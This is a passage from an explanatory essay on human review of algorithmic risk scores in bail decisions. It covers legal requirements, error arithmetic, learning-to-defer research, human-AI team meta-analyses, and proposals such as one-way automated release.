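The final law requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision, and allows no decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Our judge almost certainly meets these requirements. A defence lawyer could argue that someone who approves nearly every recommendation isn't really making decisions, but the statute contains no test of how long the official spends, what they know or how independently they decide that would support the argument. It does preserve any right under other laws to object to the tool's recommendation.

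The first version would have been more useful. If our judge had to write down why she accepted each recommendation, a lawyer could see whether she ever mentioned anything besides the score. Even if she wrote "agree with assessment" 980 times out of 1,000, the lawyer could use that record as evidence.

The final law is broader than the EU's AI Act in one way. It covers "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and makes recommendations or predictions, so it probably includes simple points tables like the PSA.

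### Federal agencies that classify their own tools

Federal agencies such as ICE have separate rules. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI. These include testing a tool before use, training its operators, and providing suitable human oversight. The memorandum doesn't bind state courts, so it wouldn't apply to our judge.

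AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. This definition could apply when an immigration officer approves 98% of an AI's recommendations in under a minute each, because the recommendation then looks like the principal basis for most of his decisions.

However, although the memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, an agency can determine that one of its own tools doesn't meet the definition. It could argue that a score only informs an officer, who makes the decision. ICE already describes the Hurricane Score in much this way. An agency could therefore use the promise of human review to avoid the rules that would require that review to be suitable. Green feared something similar when he wrote that such promises protect flawed tools.

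The CJEU rejected a similar argument in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA said its clients made the decisions, but the court looked at how strongly those clients relied on the score. A federal agency could do the same by checking its override records before classifying a tool.

### What a defendant could prove

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review or a maximum rate of agreement with the algorithm. A fixed time would be too long for some cases and too short for others, and a judge with a quota of overrides might reject good recommendations to meet it. But without such limits, a defendant has to show from other evidence that the review was inadequate.

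A defendant will usually know only about his own case. The shoplifter in our example could see that the judge spent 50 seconds on him, but not that she approved 980 of the other 1,000 recommendations. If anyone has that record, it is the court or the company that runs its software. The UK requires agencies to tell people about solely automated decisions, but an agency that believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved has no reason to think this duty applies. The defendant may therefore need the evidence to show that he has a right to ask for it.

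Laws also differ in whether they look at one decision or at a pattern. Under *Loomis*, the test is whether the judge gave adequate reasons in the individual case, while the SCHUFA ruling depends on what usually happens after a low score. A judge could therefore give acceptable reasons every time under *Loomis* while following the tool so consistently that EU law would treat the score as the decision.

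Even weak rules can prohibit some systems. Illinois doesn't let judges deny release because of a score alone. Virginia's law covers parole, so it would arguably prohibit a bar like Louisiana's on parole hearings, unless a later statute allowed one. In the EU, a national law could authorise such a bar only if it let prisoners obtain human intervention.

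## When to require review, and how to arrange it

A court can obey all these laws and still have a reviewer who makes its decisions worse. Whether she helps depends on how often the algorithm is wrong, how many of its errors she catches, and how many of its correct recommendations she changes.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an algorithm errs in a share *e* of cases. It might recommend jail for someone who would have come to court, or release for someone who won't. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *s* of the correct recommendations. Review then reduces errors only if:

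*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases, using invented numbers.

| | Careless reviewer | Careful reviewer | Careful reviewer, better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's error rate (*e*) | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Errors the reviewer corrects (*c*) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct recommendations she spoils (*s*) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 980 (2%) |
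| **Effect of review** | **5 more errors** | **22 fewer errors** | **12 more errors** |

The careless reviewer does slightly more harm than good, even though she catches as many errors as the careful one. A careful reviewer can also do more harm than good when the algorithm improves, as in the last column, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. A court that buys a more accurate tool should therefore check again whether its reviewers help.

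Review also takes time. The careful reviewer in the middle column removes one error for about every 45 cases she reads. At ten minutes a case, she spends about seven and a half hours for each error she removes. That is little time to spend if the error would have put someone in jail for two months, but a lot if it is a missed hearing that a text message could have prevented.

The rule counts all errors equally, but few people think they are equally bad. Suppose the 40 errors the careless reviewer corrected were 30 needless detentions and 10 mistaken releases, and the 45 she added were 15 needless detentions and 30 mistaken releases. The court ends up with 15 fewer needless detentions and 20 more mistaken releases. That is an improvement if a needless detention is more than a third worse than a mistaken release. A reviewer who feared blame would probably shift the errors the other way, toward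 needless detentions.

Because of the selective labels problem, nobody knows *e* in detention cases. A court could still use random assignment to test review, much as Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA printout. In a random half of the cases where the algorithm recommended release, the release would take effect at once, and in the other half a judge would decide. Running the same trial on recommendations to detain would mean jailing people on an algorithm's recommendation alone.

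### Sending cases to whoever handles them better

A system could decide some cases itself and pass only the rest to a person. In an approach called learning to defer, the system learns from data which cases people handle better than it does. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea and used a bail judge as one of its examples.

Earlier systems referred cases to a person when the algorithm was unsure. Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how accurately the person would decide those cases. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but often misses a form without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor would make things worse if the doctor misses that form even more often. Similarly, an algorithm that is unsure about one group of defendants shouldn't necessarily pass them to a judge who is biased against that group.

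*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the ideal rule, which is to hand a case to a person when that person is at least as likely as the algorithm to get it right. Suppose the algorithm has a 60% chance of being right about our shoplifter, and the judge is right about 70% of defendants like him. The judge should then decide his case. If the algorithm's chance is only 55% for another defendant, but the judge is right about half of such people, the algorithm should decide, even though it is less likely to be right than it was about the shoplifter.

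Following this rule requires knowing how often the judge is right about each kind of defendant. Madras and colleagues found real decisions hard to obtain and evaluate, so they simulated three kinds of decision-maker: an accurate one who ignored fairness, a heavily biased one, and an inconsistent one. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, less biased or both. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) acknowledges that methods in this field typically need records of experts' decisions and assume that experts' behavior doesn't change over time. Its own tests also used artificial experts.

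Real experts' accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They designed a system that tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and sends that person fewer cases when they are doing badly. It outperformed standard methods, though again with simulated experts.

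A bail court couldn't supply that information about the people it detains. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that get feedback late and only on some cases, but a court never gets this feedback on detainees, so no method could use it.

Letting either the person or the algorithm decide alone can also waste information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that even the best possible deferral rule can do worse than a system that combines information from both. The algorithm may be better at weighing the shoplifter's record, while only the judge hears about the hospital.

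### What experiments on people and AI have found

Bail courts usually give the judge a recommendation and let her make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

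*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI by the same researchers, covers 420 mostly newer papers. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
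| Whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 review, the loss was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as bail judges do.

The average covers two kinds of experiment with very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI alone, but it did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment cited in the 2024 review shows both patterns, using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task.

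| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The algorithm's error rate, *e*, was 27% in both tasks. Human reviewers added four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm. If they are right, a reviewer's skill at the task matters more than her willingness to override the algorithm.

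Neither review settles the question for bail, because judges seem to be better than the algorithm in some courts and worse in others. Where the law requires a judge, the useful comparison is between judges who see a score and judges who don't. In that comparison, AI usually helped in the experiments, though the PSA made no clear difference in Dane County.

The newer review has limits too. It excluded simple predictive models, so it doesn't cover tools like the PSA. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone.

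In the 2026 review, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways that affected the results. Still, dividing the work suits bail decisions, where software could add up the points while the judge and lawyers concentrated on information missing from the record.

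### Making reviewers more careful

The EDPS recommends several ways to improve human review, though it mostly offers reasons and examples rather than measurements of how well they work.

A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the algorithm's. Some radiologists work this way, and the EDPS says it can reduce automation bias. In court, the record would also show when a score had changed a decision. If a judge wrote "signature bond" and then set cash bail after seeing the score, the defendant's lawyer would have evidence of reliance, which is otherwise hard to get. But a judge who knows she can revise her first answer may not think hard about it, and a three-minute hearing leaves little time for two decisions.

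Caseload limits would give reviewers more time. A commissioner in Dane County who hears 40 cases in 150 minutes has less than four minutes for each, and a limit of 20 would double that. More time might not have helped much in the Polish employment offices that the EDPS describes. Advisers there could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

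Extra minutes would probably help most if the court used them to hear new information. A limit could also hurt defendants if the 21st person had to spend another night in jail, so a county that adopts one would need more commissioners.

Airports use planted errors to keep screeners alert. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. Where judges decide on paper, as in Utah, a court could mix closed cases, some with wrong scores, into their files. It could then estimate *c* and *s* for mistakes that a judge can detect from the file.

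Kentucky required judges to give reasons only when they departed from the default, which made agreement less work. Requiring reasons for agreement too, as the first version of Virginia's bill did, would remove that advantage, but judges might then give the same stock reasons every time. A better rule might require specific reasons whenever a judge detains someone or sets cash bail, whatever the algorithm recommended. Release would then be less work, which suits a system that presumes people innocent.

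Adding a second reviewer can reduce or increase errors, depending on how the court combines the two reviewers' decisions. Suppose two reviewers like the careless one in the first table decide the same 1,000 cases separately, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can override the algorithm alone, they correct 64 errors but add about 88. If both must agree to override it, they correct only 16 but add about two. Requiring agreement therefore reduces total errors, even though either reviewer working alone would increase them.

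In practice, two reviewers would probably make related mistakes, because both would see the same printout and police statement. Skitka's pairs of students did about as badly as students working alone. Grimon and Mills found that access to the algorithm improved fairness more when larger teams of social workers used it, but the county hadn't assigned workers to teams at random. A court that could afford a second reviewer might use one only for detention decisions, and detain people only if both reviewers agreed.

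A prompt hearing with a defence lawyer seems more promising than any of these measures because it gives the judge new information, such as the shoplifter's hospital stay. The other measures mostly make her more careful with the information she already has.

The evidence for this is indirect. Dane County's commissioner heard from lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from a written report. The commissioner did better relative to his county's algorithm than the judges did relative to theirs, but the counties also differed in their judges, tools and thresholds. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's study, who did well, also had information that the algorithm lacked. Even if the benefit is uncertain, giving the lawyer the printout an hour earlier would take almost no extra effort.

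### Asking whom bail would change

Even with better review of a risk score, the judge doesn't know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues propose triage scores that would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each of four groups.

| Group | If released | If given cash bail | What bail does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | Nothing useful |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | Prevents an arrest |
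| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | Causes an arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | Nothing useful |

A risk score combines the preventable and hopeless groups, because people in both would be arrested again if released. It also combines the safe and backlash groups. So two sets of defendants can have the same risk score but respond very differently to bail, as in this invented example.

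| | 100 people in set A | 100 people in set B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 60 |
| Preventable | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | 5 | 10 |
| Hopeless | 5 | 25 |
| **New arrests if all are released** | **30** | **30** |
| **New arrests if all get cash bail** | **10** | **35** |

Everyone in both sets has a 30% risk score. Imposing bail on set A prevents 20 arrests, while imposing it on set B causes five more arrests. Even for set A, bail is worthwhile only if one bail order does less than a fifth as much harm as a new offence, because the court has to impose it on 100 people to prevent 20 arrests.

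Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, including their extra penalty for needless bail. This lets them distinguish between two defendants who pay bail and stay out of trouble, one because of the bail and the other because he was never going to offend. A standard analysis treats these cases alike because it looks only at the decision and its result.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, but Imai and colleagues can still estimate how well a policy performs on average if they add a further assumption to those behind their Utah results. They assume that the loss from what happened and the regret over what might have happened add together. They haven't built a triage score for any court, and they note that officials would first have to decide how to value each outcome.

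Cash bail is also different from detention. Someone in jail can't commit a new offence outside it, so detention seems to prevent offences by almost everyone until they are released. A fair triage score for detention would have to count what happens after release, including any offences that follow because someone lost a job or a home while in jail.

For now, judges could at least ask which intervention would help, as Grimon and Mills's social workers seem to have done. Triage scores are meant to answer that question. A man who forgot his last hearing may need a reminder, which bail doesn't provide. A county could encourage judges to ask by printing the available options beside the score, with what is known about how well each works.

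### Letting an algorithm release but not detain

Under one-way automation, an algorithm may release people but only a person may detain them, as in the release rule that Louisiana could have adopted. The table shows what might have happened in the two PSA trials if recommendations of release without a deposit had been binding.

| Share released without a deposit | Dane County | Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
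| Judge saw the PSA and decided every case | 74% | 24% |
| PSA's release recommendations were binding | 82% | 70% |

(The second row assumes that judges would have decided the remaining cases as they did in the trials.)

The Utah data also give a rough measure of what judges achieved by reviewing release recommendations. For every 100 defendants the PSA recommended for release, judges who saw that recommendation set cash bail or ordered detention for about 72. At the rates Imai and colleagues report, about 11 of those 72 had a new arrest within two years and 61 did not. If these people would have behaved the same way after release, the judges were right to override the recommendation in 11 cases and wrong in 61. Their review would then have been worthwhile only if a mistaken release was at least five or six times as bad as a needless bail or detention order.

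The judges may have done better than this comparison shows, because bail or time in jail may have kept some of the 61 from being arrested. Their choices were also better than random, since about 15% of the people they refused to release had a new arrest, compared with 12% of those they released. They may have noticed something that the PSA missed, but if the aim was to prevent new arrests, they refused to release far too many people.

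Recommendations to detain give a reviewer many more errors to correct than recommendations to release. By Calaveras County's figures, 65 of every 100 people with the highest risk score for missing court would appear if released. Suppose a tool recommended jail for all 100. A reviewer who caught 40% of the errors and wrongly overturned 5% of the correct recommendations would spare 26 people needless detention and mistakenly release about two. So a court with few judges would do better to have them focus on the people the algorithm recommends detaining.

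The most serious objection to automatic release is that nobody would catch the mistaken release of a dangerous person. The shoplifter's scores would be the same if the police statement described threats with a knife but the charge didn't change. Utah's software also couldn't read some records from other states, so a person with a long record elsewhere might appear to have none. A court could withhold automatic release when records are incomplete, and let prosecutors request a hearing when they have evidence the score leaves out.

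Prosecutors could use that second exception so often that the rule would rarely apply. In one Illinois county, they sought detention in 95% of eligible cases. A court could limit this by requiring prosecutors to name a specific fact that isn't already in the score and to prove it at the hearing. The defendant would go home until then unless the alleged danger was immediate.

Victims would also have no say in automatic releases. Defenders of the rule can reply that the state needs a stronger justification for jailing someone than for leaving him free, though that won't satisfy someone hurt by a released defendant. A cautious court could start by automatically releasing only people with the lowest scores, then raise the threshold one point at a time, stopping when missed hearings or new arrests exceeded a level it announced in advance.
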